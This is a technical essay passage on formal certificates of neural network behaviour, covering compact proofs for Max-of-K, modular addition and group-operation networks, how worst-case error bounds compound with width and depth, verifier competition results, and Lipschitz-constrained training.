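The way the proof counts lists probably explains much of this. The proof accepts a third number only if the network would still be right with *c* copies of it. Suppose the maximum is 60 and the network would be wrong on a list with a single 60 and nineteen 59s. The proof then does not count any list with a single 60 and at least one 59 as correct, even if the other eighteen numbers are tiny. With only one 59, and the rest tiny, the 60 would still get more than three times as much attention as the 59, and the network would probably be right.

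This loss compounds with the length of the list. If one of the 60 smaller values fails, the share of lists that avoid it is (59/60)^*c*, where *c* is the number of other numbers in the list. That is 95% for three other numbers and 73% for nineteen. The measured bounds fall more slowly than this, so networks trained on longer lists presumably separate neighboring numbers better, but not enough to cancel the effect.

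The bound is lower with 128 numbers than with 64. If only one neighboring value failed each time, the larger vocabulary should raise the bound, because a random list would be less likely to contain that value. More of the neighboring values must therefore be failing in the networks with 128 numbers, perhaps because they have to distinguish twice as many numbers with the same width of 32.

The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of lists uncertified at *K* = 4, 5.9% at 5, 8.6% at 10 and 11.6% at 20, so each doubling of the length adds roughly three percentage points. The cubic bound also varies more between networks as lists get longer, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points at *K* = 5 and 4 points at *K* = 20. With only four lengths, it is hard to say whether the uncertified share would keep growing at this rate, level off or grow faster.

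With only 64 numbers, the task isn't a useful test on much longer lists. A random list of 20 contains a 63 about 27% of the time, and a list of 100 does so about 79% of the time. On lists of a thousand, a network could score almost perfectly by always answering 63, and certifying that network would show little about how certificates scale. Testing much longer inputs would require a larger vocabulary, and therefore a proof whose computation grows more slowly than *v*³.

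### What the experiment held fixed

The experiment varies the input length and, in one case, the vocabulary. Every network has one layer and a width of 32, with no nonlinear layer after attention. The replacement argument depends on this design, because the head's output is then a single weighted average of fixed table entries. In a deeper network, the values a later layer averages would already depend on the rest of the list.

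New networks are also trained for each list length, so the results compare separate groups of networks and don't show what would happen if one network received increasingly long inputs.

Nobody ran the enumeration beyond *K* = 4. Gross and colleagues instead calculated how much computation it would take and estimated the networks' true accuracy by importance sampling, which draws some kinds of list more often than others and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The tightness of the bounds for longer lists depends on those estimates, but the bounds themselves don't, because the program calculates them from the weights.

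The certificates also assume that every list is equally likely. One could reweight the cases to cover another distribution, but if that distribution is far from the training distribution, too little of the proof effort might go to the lists that matter most.

The task also has an exact definition, which the proof uses to group lists by their maximum. Grouping a language model's inputs this way would be much harder.

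Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach can scale to larger models, and think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can. In their view, the parts of a network for which they could not find short proofs were mostly parts they did not understand. A more practical obstacle, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, is that people have so far had to write these proofs by hand. One handwritten argument was enough for all 755 networks here because they share a design and a task.

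## Networks with nonlinear layers: modular addition and group operations

The Max-of-*K* networks have no nonlinear layer after attention, so Gross and colleagues could multiply most of their matrices together and work from a few tables. This doesn't work for the MLPs in a language model. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and then multiplies by another matrix. The function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Researchers call each unit that applies the function a neuron.

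### How ReLU multiplies the cases

A ReLU neuron is either off, and outputs zero, or on, and passes its value along. Once we know which neurons are on, the layer is linear and we can multiply the matrices together. But each neuron splits the inputs differently, so 10 neurons can divide them into up to 1,024 cases, and 512 neurons into up to 2⁵¹². A small set of inputs limits how many of these cases occur, but then a proof that checks each case separately may take little less work than checking every input.

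*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a chain of *k* square matrices, each with *m*² entries. The matrices alone multiply into one, so *m*² numbers describe a chain of any length. If a ReLU follows each matrix, the description needs all *km*² numbers, and the complexity can grow exponentially with depth. Gross told Filan that nonlinear steps seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress, and that interpretability researchers should concentrate on them.

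### Modular addition as an integral over a circle

Yip and colleagues chose modular addition as their test case. It works like addition on a clock with 59 hours, where 50 + 20 makes 70, which wraps around to 11. They trained a one-layer transformer, with width 128 and 512 neurons, on 80% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers until it got every pair right. They fixed the attention to always weight the two numbers equally, which leaves ReLU as the only nonlinear step. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into and comes out of the MLP in such networks, but they had checked the output by running the MLP on every input.

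The network places each number on a circle. At frequency 12, for example, adding one to a number moves it 12/59 of the way around. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses four frequencies, each with its own circle. On a circle where adding one moves a number by an angle ω, attention averages the points for the two inputs, *a* and *b*, and their midpoint lies in the direction ω(*a* + *b*)/2 or directly opposite. The MLP has to double this angle. Doubling either of the two possible angles gives the same direction, ω(*a* + *b*), which is the position of the right answer.

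Nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency. Neuron *i* has an angle φᵢ that determines which midpoints switch it on. Its effect on the score of each possible answer *c* follows a wave, whose angle is almost exactly twice φᵢ. Because the neurons' angles lie fairly evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons is close to taking an integral over all angles:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\varphi_i\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\varphi_i)\;\approx\;\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi$$

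Here *wᵢ* is the weight of neuron *i*. The formula leaves out a factor for the midpoint's distance from the center of the circle, which is the same for every *c*.

The symmetry of the circle then allows a short proof. Write θ for φ + ω(*a* + *b*)/2. Since φ goes once around the circle, so does θ, and its starting point makes no difference. The integral becomes

$$\cos(\omega(a+b-c))\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos\theta]\,\cos 2\theta\,d\theta=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$$

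The inputs and the answer now appear only outside the integral, and the score is highest when *c* is the right answer. The integral itself equals 2/3 for every pair. The argument works as long as this number is positive, so it depends very little on which nonlinear function the network uses, as Gross explained to Filan.

A real network has a finite number of neurons, so a proof must bound the difference between the sum and the integral. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a rectangle under a curve, with its width given by the neuron's weights and its height by the curve's value at φᵢ. The curve's value changes by at most twice the change in its input (its Lipschitz constant is at most 2), so at a distance *d* from φᵢ, the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2*d*. Adding up these error bounds takes one pass through the neurons, and the total is valid for every *a*, *b* and *c*. A smaller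 term covers output angles that aren't exactly double the input angles.

Gross estimated that the new argument would take roughly *P* + *N* work, which was his target, where *P* is the number of weights in this part of the network and *N* is the number of data points. With 3,481 pairs and 65,536 weights in each matrix, that would be about 3,300 times less work than running the MLP on every pair, ignoring constant factors.

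The table gives the errors for the four frequencies as a fraction of the integral's average size. Assuming the layer outputs nothing would give an error of 1, so only bounds below 1 are informative.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are non-vacuous, but they are about 11 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. The figures in the table also cover only the |*x*|/2 part of ReLU, which equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. The *x*/2 part is linear, so a proof can handle it separately by multiplying matrices. When Yip and colleagues applied their method to the whole of ReLU, the bound for frequency 12 was larger than the integral, and the other three bounds were about 80% to 95% of the integral.

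They repeated the analysis on networks trained from 151 random starting points. In 100 of these networks, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. Those 100 networks use 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors are below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies. In that group, the median bound is 47% of the integral's size.

### Why the bounds stay loose

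The bound assumes that the rectangles' errors all add up. In the trained networks, overestimates in some places largely cancel underestimates in others. Gross told Filan that the researchers know which points on the circle the network samples, but not why those points approximate the integral so well. Yip and colleagues tried to account for the cancellation by tracking where the rectangles overlap and where they leave gaps, but found no efficient way to do this that improved the bound.

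Later papers describe the angles in more detail. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that they are nearly uniform within each frequency, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds uniform angles in a more general version of the task. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) prove that an idealized ReLU network with random angles is almost certain to add correctly if it is wide enough. These results help explain why a typical wide network is accurate. But a certificate is about one particular network, which might be one of the rare exceptions, so the proof still has to check its angles.

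Wider networks should have tighter certificates of this kind. Doubling the number of neurons would halve the bound on the rectangles' error if the angles were evenly spaced. With random angles, the bound would shrink more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons. The error from imperfect doubling of the angles needn't shrink at all. Yip and colleagues didn't test any of this, because all their networks have 512 neurons.

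They also bounded the integral's error, not a network's accuracy, so their result is not yet a behavioral certificate. A full certificate would have to cover several terms they neglected, including the connection that bypasses the MLP and the weaker frequencies in each neuron. The weaker frequencies matter because the main one gives almost no signal when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other on the circle, which puts their midpoint close to the center. In about 84% of neurons, the second-strongest frequency is twice the main one, and it helps most with these pairs. In the closely examined network, the main frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs, but a proof that assumed the worst case for the remaining few percent would treat a useful part of the mechanism as noise.

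### Group operations and the idealized network

The symmetry in the modular addition networks inspired a study of a broader family of tasks, and that study did produce accuracy certificates for whole networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to combine two elements of a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Their main example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives one of 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements and has to identify the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

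The networks represent the rearrangements geometrically. In the simplest case, the weights contain five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and rearranging the five objects shuffles the points in the same way. Each ordered pair of points has at least one neuron, so a complete set has 25 neurons. Changing the inputs only changes which neuron performs which part of the computation, much as changing the inputs in modular addition only moves the starting point on the circle.

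In a network that followed this pattern exactly, the score of a possible answer *z* for inputs *x* and *y* would depend only on what must be inserted between *x* and *y* to get *z*. The right answer requires inserting nothing. The margin, which is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score, would therefore be the same for all 14,400 pairs, and a single forward pass would be enough to find it.

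The certificate starts from an explanation that assigns each neuron its place in the pattern. As usual, the work of finding these assignments doesn't count toward the proof's length. The verifier checks that the points shuffle as they should, builds the idealized network and computes its margin. For each pair of inputs, it then bounds how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

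The certified accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The bounds were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others, with an average of 50.4%. Checking a certificate took 0.75 seconds on average, and enumeration took 2.20 seconds. In 0.75 seconds, enumeration could cover about a third of the pairs and prove an accuracy of about 34%. The certificates therefore prove a much higher accuracy than enumeration could in the same time on networks that fit the explanation, and a lower one on the rest.

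Wu and colleagues found that many networks with poor bounds depart from the pattern. Some lack neurons for certain pairs of points. In others, a direction that should be the same for every neuron varies. These networks also tend to have larger weights and a worse training loss. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%.

The same task allowed a direct comparison between explanations. Other researchers had proposed that each neuron responds the same way to every rearrangement within certain blocks, called cosets. *Evaluating Explanations* uses the conflict between this account and another account of the same networks to show why the field needs better ways to choose between explanations. The coset account had passed tests in which its proponents altered parts of a network and observed the effect. But when Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on networks trained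 to add modulo 53, where the account cannot be true, the results went in the same direction.

Certificates separated the explanations much more clearly. Wu and colleagues built a coset verifier whose computation grows at the same rate as their own verifier's, and it certified 0% every time. The coset account describes individual neurons correctly but leaves out too much about how they combine, so the proof had to assume the worst about too many things. Wu and colleagues caution that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, so the 0% is not strong evidence against the coset account. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a 0% bound is against one.

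Even with the better explanation, neither of the two methods that Wu and colleagues tried gave a meaningful bound on the loss, a measure of error that also depends on how confident the network is. A good bound on the loss requires the margin to exceed the gap by a lot, whereas accuracy only requires the margin to exceed it.

### What happens as the group grows

Both tasks take exactly two inputs, so the number of input pairs grows only as the square of the group's size. There is therefore no exponential growth to remove, unlike in Max-of-*K*, where a small amount of understanding was enough to remove it. If |*G*| is the size of the group and *m* the number of neurons, enumeration takes time proportional to *m*|*G*|³ and the certificate *m*|*G*|², so the saving grows in proportion to |*G*|. For S₅ this suggests a factor of 120, but the measured factor is about 3, presumably because constant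 factors and overheads matter a lot in such small computations.

The network has about 3*m*|*G*| parameters, so certificate length per parameter also grows in proportion to |*G*|. Certificates for larger groups should therefore be shorter relative to enumeration but longer relative to the network.

That assumes equal tightness, and there is little evidence about tightness. Wu and colleagues also obtained non-vacuous bounds for two smaller groups, but the share of networks that departed from the explanation didn't rise or fall steadily with group size. It was 48% for the group of 24 elements, 78% for the group of 60 and 45% for S₅, which has 120. Networks seemed more likely to lack some of the neurons they needed when the group required many points relative to its size. The number of neurons in a complete set grows as the square of the number of points, so a group that needs 10 points instead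 of 5 requires 100 neurons instead of 25.

Nearly all of the verifier's computation goes into bounding the gap between the idealized network and the real one. For S₅, finding the idealized margin takes on the order of 15,000 operations, while bounding the gap takes on the order of 1.8 million. The verifier still computes the neurons' values for every pair of inputs, and it saves time mainly by not computing all 120 output scores for each pair. Wu and colleagues also derived a looser bound on the gap that avoids going through the pairs and takes time proportional to *m*|*G*|, about enough to read each parameter once, but their reported results use the slower bound.

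Gross described this to Filan as a division between two kinds of explanation. One covers how a network could compute the answer, which for group operations involves some elegant mathematics. The other covers why this particular network comes close to doing so, and consists mostly of tedious matrix bounds. The techniques for these bounds may be easier to reuse. According to Gross, those from Max-of-*K* worked unchanged for both modular addition and group operations, and should work for other networks built from matrix multiplications. Reusing them would reduce the human effort each new network requires, but not the size of the gap, which can grow as errors pass through more layers.

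### Whether symmetry carries over to language

Filan objected that group theory is the study of symmetry, so networks trained on group operations were bound to have symmetries, and that language doesn't look nearly as symmetric. Gross replied that he meant symmetry in a broader sense. In his view, useful symmetries exist when some differences between inputs are irrelevant, and irrelevant in the same way across many cases. For example, he expects a language model to treat synonyms alike, which would let a proof merge them into one case.

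There is some evidence of symmetry in language itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry makes word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle, and their predictions also matched the representations in large language models. The circle persisted even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months.

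Language does have some structure of this kind, so the objection is too strong if it denies this. But the symmetry in a group task is exact, and the right answer for one pair determines the right answer for all the others. Two months are interchangeable only in some respects, and a good model should complete a sentence about Christmas differently for December and July. If a proof treated them as identical, the gap between the idealized and the real network would include these differences as well as noise.

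Merging synonyms would also save much less than using the symmetry of a group, which reduces 14,400 input pairs to one case. If every token in a vocabulary of 200,000 had one perfect synonym, merging each token with its synonym would reduce the information per token from 17.6 bits to 16.6, and the number of cases would still grow exponentially with the length of the text. On a fixed dataset, merging would help only where two texts were identical apart from their synonyms, which is rare for long texts. Gross suggested a modest starting point for large models: merging data points that differ only in the capitalization of a word. He thought a bound could remain non-vacuous after that, but that most existing interpretability work more complicated than this would make it vacuous.

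## How worst-case errors grow with width and depth

Much of the difference between an idealized network and a real one consists of small leftover terms with no known pattern, or structureless noise. These terms mostly cancel in a trained network, but a proof has to assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues call the compounding of this noise a key challenge for compact proofs, because the gap between the actual error and the worst-case bound can grow with every matrix in the network.

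### A small error in four matrices

Gross and colleagues ran into the problem inside a single layer. The attention table of a Max-of-*K* network is a product of four matrices, two that represent the numbers and two that belong to the attention head. To avoid multiplying them all out, they took the strongest one or two patterns out of each matrix and combined those exactly, as a sum of 35 simple products. The remaining term was the product of the four leftover matrices, which look like noise.

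Attention depends on differences between scores, so the proof needs a limit on how far apart two entries in the same row of this leftover product can be. In the network they examined most closely, the largest difference is 1.85. In the same units, a number's score rises by about 7 each time the number goes up by one, so the largest difference is about a quarter of that rise. The table shows how large each proof method has to assume this difference is.

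| How the proof bounds the leftover difference | Bound | Steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row-difference method, with two patterns removed from every matrix | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Row-difference method | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
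| Row-difference method, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than this value and can be computed in one pass over the entries. Gross and colleagues knew of no tighter bound that a proof could always check faster than a full decomposition. The row-difference method multiplies the absolute value of each entry in one matrix by the difference between the largest and smallest entries in the matching row of the next.

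The bound that takes the least computation is nearly 1,500 times the true value. It allows the noise to be six times as large as the whole range of scores from 0 to 63, so a proof that used it would certify nothing. The one-matrix-at-a-time version of the row-difference method also takes little more than one look at each parameter, and it gives a much tighter bound. But when Gross and colleagues used it for the attention table, along with a simplified direct path, the certified accuracy for this network still fell from 63.5% to 29.3%.

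Bounding the four matrices separately is loose because multiplying their largest singular values assumes that each matrix's output points exactly along the direction the next one lengthens most. The leftover product can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 7.6, while the separate figures (about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4) multiply to about 30.

### How the bound grows with depth

The same thing happens between layers. Suppose that each layer of a simplified network introduces a new error of size at most *δ*, and magnifies any error already present by at most a factor of *K*. *K* is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If *e* is the bound after some layer, the bound after the next one is *Ke* + *δ*. Starting from zero, the bound after *L* layers is

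$$\delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{L-1}) = \delta\,\frac{K^L-1}{K-1}$$

When *K* is 1, the sum is *Lδ*. The table compares a few values of *K* for 12 layers, as in the smallest GPT-2, and 96 layers, as in GPT-3.

| Assumption | 12 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| *K* = 0.9 | 7*δ* | 10*δ* |
| *K* = 1 | 12*δ* | 96*δ* |
| *K* = 1.1 | 21*δ* | 94,000*δ* |
| *K* = 2 | 4,095*δ* | 8 × 10²⁸*δ* |
| Unrelated errors, lengths preserved | 3.5*δ* | 9.8*δ* |

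A value of 2 is not especially pessimistic for a transformer, because each layer adds its output to its input through a residual connection. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that this addition can double an error even when the layer's own computation magnifies nothing, if the error in the output points in the same direction as the error in the input.

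The last row is closer to what one would expect in practice if the layers neither stretch nor shrink errors and each new error points in an unrelated direction. The errors then combine like the perpendicular sides of a right triangle, so their total length grows only as the square root of *L*. At 96 layers, the bound for *K* = 2 is about 10²⁸ times larger than that total. To keep the bound below 1, each layer's error would have to be under about 10⁻²⁹. Double-precision arithmetic rounds at around 10⁻¹⁶, so rounding alone would make the bound useless, even if someone understood every layer perfectly.

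The bound is very sensitive to *K*. At 96 layers, it is a thousand times larger for *K* = 1.1 than for *K* = 1, and if *K* is even slightly below 1, the bound stops growing with depth. Whether a certificate remains useful for a deep network therefore depends mostly on what value of *K* a proof can establish for each layer.

### How the bound grows with width

A network with random weights gives a rough idea of how *K* depends on width. If the entries of a *d* × *d* matrix are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/*d*, the matrix roughly preserves the length of a typical vector, so a typical error neither grows nor shrinks.

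A proof that uses the largest singular value must include more error growth. For a large random matrix of this kind, that value is close to 2, so the bound loses about a factor of 2 per layer whether the network has 32 dimensions or 12,288.

A cheaper proof keeps track of each entry separately. It records that every entry of the error lies between −*ε* and *ε*, and assumes that all of them take whichever sign does the most harm. One entry of the output can then be off by *ε* times the sum of the absolute values in a row of the matrix. The average absolute value of each weight is √(2/(π*d*)), and a row has *d* of them, so the bound grows by

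$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}$$

per layer. With random signs the true error in each entry would stay near *ε*. The loss is a factor of 4.5 per layer at the toy network's width of 32, and 88 at GPT-3's width of 12,288. Over 96 layers at that width, the bound would grow to about 10¹⁸⁷ times the original error.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the loss with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds these together. The result is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. But an entry-by-entry proof does not account for the sum and the difference coming from the same inputs, so it allows any value between −4 and 4.

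They also measured the effect, somewhat by accident, when splitting a verifier's work between two graphics processors forced it to use entry-by-entry bounds in parts of the network. For two trained networks of width 256, the resulting bounds were off by 4 to 6 with four layers and by 750 to 792 with six. The formula for random weights predicts that two more layers of this width make the loss 163 times larger, and the measured increases are about 140 and 190 times. Some of this agreement may be luck, since there are only two networks and their weights are trained rather than random.

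The leftover matrices in the Max-of-*K* network also behave much like random ones. For a random square matrix of width *d*, the Frobenius norm is about √*d*/2 times the largest singular value, or 2.8 times at a width of 32. The ratio for the two leftover attention matrices is 2.9, based on Gross and colleagues' figures.

Error growth from width is easier to avoid than error growth from depth, because a proof can use singular values. Confirming the largest singular value of a *d*-by-*d* matrix takes on the order of *d*³ operations. At GPT-3's width, this is about as much computation as running that part of the network on a few thousand tokens, which is little compared with running it on a dataset of trillions. Width still loosens the bound by a factor of about √*d* at the output, because a limit on the total length of an error allows all of it to fall on one output score, while a typical error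 would be spread over all of them. This loss occurs only once, so it doesn't compound.

The factor of 2 per layer is harder to remove, because with a nonlinear step between layers there is no single matrix product to compute. If the layers were purely linear, a proof could multiply their matrices together and bound the product. Random matrix theory puts the largest singular value of a product of 96 random matrices at about 16, whereas multiplying the separate bounds gives 2⁹⁶. For four matrices, the same theory predicts that multiplying the separate bounds gives a result 4.6 times too large, and for Gross and colleagues' four leftover matrices it was about 4 times too large.

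A model can have more parameters than another without being wider or deeper. Solar Open 2, for example, has more parameters than GPT-3 but is only a third as wide. Mixture-of-experts models like this one grow largely by adding alternative MLPs side by side, so the error along a token's path doesn't necessarily build up faster. A proof would still have to bound every expert that some token might use.

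### Why cancellation is hard to certify

Errors in a wide network tend to cancel because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions is typically around 1/√*d*, which is 0.18 at a width of 32 and 0.009 at 12,288. Errors should therefore cancel more in wider networks in practice, even though entry-by-entry bounds on those errors get worse.

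To use this fact, a proof has to show that a given network's directions are nearly at right angles to each other, because a small fraction of random sets contain two that aren't. The obvious way is to compare every pair. Gross told Filan that doing this faster for randomly chosen vectors would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

An MLP in GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons, each with an input direction given by 12,288 weights. Comparing all 1.2 billion pairs of directions takes about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or about 49,000 per weight. The number of FLOPs per weight grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so certificate length per parameter would rise with width. The comparisons still take modest compute relative to enumerating a large dataset.

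Bounding the pairwise angles also gives a weaker result than one might hope. If 96 errors each have length 1 and no two have a cosine above 0.05, their sum could still be as long as 23.5. That is much less than the 96 possible with no information about the angles, but more than twice the 9.8 typical of unrelated errors.

A bigger obstacle is that the error from simplifying a layer differs for each piece of text, and so do the angles between errors from different layers. A proof can check the directions of a network's neurons once because they are fixed, but computing these errors and angles for every text would be enumeration again. A shorter proof needs a general reason why the errors don't line up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, human-readable reason exists. In the modular addition networks, researchers knew that the errors in a single layer largely canceled but couldn't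 find an efficient way to prove it.

Gross suggested borrowing from derandomization, a branch of computer science that replaces random choices with systematic ones that have the same useful properties. If a network's directions followed a known construction, the construction could guarantee the angles between them without comparing every pair. Someone would have to move the trained weights into such an arrangement without damaging the network, and this step is so far only an idea. Gross told Filan, however, that he had not yet hit anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. Gross and colleagues also mention replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior, which would mean giving up the proof.

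### Tighter bounds need more cases

Even without a reason for the cancellation, a proof can get a tighter bound by dividing the inputs into smaller groups. Inputs in a small group produce similar values inside the network, which leaves less room for worst-case error. Gross told Filan that in his own work on Max-of-*K*, he would choose a proof length, such as the cube of the vocabulary size, and then decide which three things to distinguish at each point in the network. These might be the last number, the maximum and the largest other number at one point, with the output under consideration replacing the largest other number at another.

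The budget runs out quickly as networks get deeper. If the bound is proportional to the width of the groups and *K* is 2, one more layer doubles the bound, and the groups must be half as wide to restore it. When the inputs can vary in *n* independent directions, halving the width multiplies the number of groups by 2^*n*. That is 32 times as many groups for a controller with five inputs, and 2³⁰⁷² times as many for a small color image with 3,072 values. On a finite dataset, the groups eventually contain one input each, so the proof checks every input individually.

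Formal verifiers automate this trade. The better ones bound the output by linear functions of the original input, rather than bounding each layer's entries separately. This preserves relations like the one in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem in two, for instance into the inputs that switch a certain neuron on and those that leave it off, and tries again on each part. This procedure, called branch and bound, always reaches an answer eventually, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so no known method is fast on every network.

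Tighter Lipschitz constants also take more computation. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, according to *LiST* (2026). Accurate approximations often require solving one large optimization problem for the whole network, and Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, report that these scale poorly. Their method breaks the problem into smaller random projections, one layer at a time.

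### How far formal verifiers reach

The results of an annual competition are a good guide to what verifiers can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Like the other leading tools, it combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

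The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. Some of its 18 problems let only one pixel vary. An image generator with up to 68 million parameters had only five inputs, and an artificial test network with up to 67 million had only two. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many directions the inputs can vary in and how many neurons could be either on or off.

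Transformers are much harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than VGG-16. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and replaced a standard normalization step with one that is easier to verify. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The language problems use even smaller networks, with about 4,000 parameters, to sort sentences into two classes. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

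Nearly all the image problems are about local robustness. Each proof covers infinitely many images close to one original, but takes at least as much computation as running the network on that original. Proving robustness around every image in a dataset therefore takes longer than running the network on each image, but gives a stronger guarantee. The competition doesn't yet require tools to output a proof that another program could check, though Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal. Such proofs would be useful, since even the winner had one incorrect or unsupported answer, and another tool had 955.

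One set of problems from the competition shows the effect of widening a network. Kaulen trained image classifiers in two widths using certified training, which optimizes for provable bounds as well as correct answers. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images, for up to 1,000 seconds each. In the table, a perturbation of 2/255 means that every color value can shift by up to 2 levels out of 255.

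| Dataset and perturbation | Width | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

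The wider network is slightly more accurate in all three pairs, but its certified accuracy is lower in two of them. The biggest drop, in the first pair, is probably due to the verifier rather than the network. If every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The extra width may well have made the network more robust while making its robustness harder to prove. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rose a little even though timeouts became more common.

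More hardware postpones these limits but doesn't change how the number of cases grows. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's other way of splitting a verifier between two processors gave exactly the same bounds as one processor and cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

### Training networks to have small bounds

All of this assumes that the network has already been trained. A developer could instead train it so that *K* stays at 1, and the bound would then grow only in proportion to depth. The usual way is to make every weight matrix orthogonal, which means it rotates vectors without changing their length. The worst case and the typical case are the same for such a matrix, so multiplying the layers' constants together loosens the bound very little.

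Brau and colleagues explain how this gives a certificate from a single forward pass. If a classifier's Lipschitz constant is *L*, and its top score exceeds the runner-up by a margin *m*, then no change to the input smaller than

$$\frac{m}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can alter the answer. (This measures the size of a change as ordinary straight-line distance.) Almost any network without attention has some finite constant, but for a network trained in the normal way the provable value is so large that the guaranteed distance is close to zero.

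Until recently these networks were small, many with under 32 million parameters, and their accuracy leveled off quickly as they grew. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They keep the matrices orthogonal throughout training, and mix information between parts of the image by shifting values sideways, which doesn't change their total length. The larger network classifies 57.0% of test images correctly, and 41.2% correctly with a guarantee against changes of up to 36/255. When they trained it for a distance of 1, accuracy fell to 41.0% and certified accuracy to 22.4%. Ordinary classifiers have reached around 90% accuracy on the same test.

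Hu and colleagues also varied depth and width separately, using 400 of the classes and a distance of 1.

| Layers | Width | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 0.57 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 0.57 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7% | 22.4% | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5% | 24.7% | 0.57 |
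| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% | 0.57 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% | 0.56 |

The share of correct answers that come with a guarantee is about the same at 16 layers as at 128, and at a width of 1,024 as at 4,096. Only the eight-layer network, which is much less accurate, has a noticeably different share. With *K* = 2, a bound would have become 2¹¹² times looser between 16 layers and 128. So worst-case errors don't have to grow with scale, at least in networks designed from the start to prevent it. That design lowers accuracy and leaves out attention.

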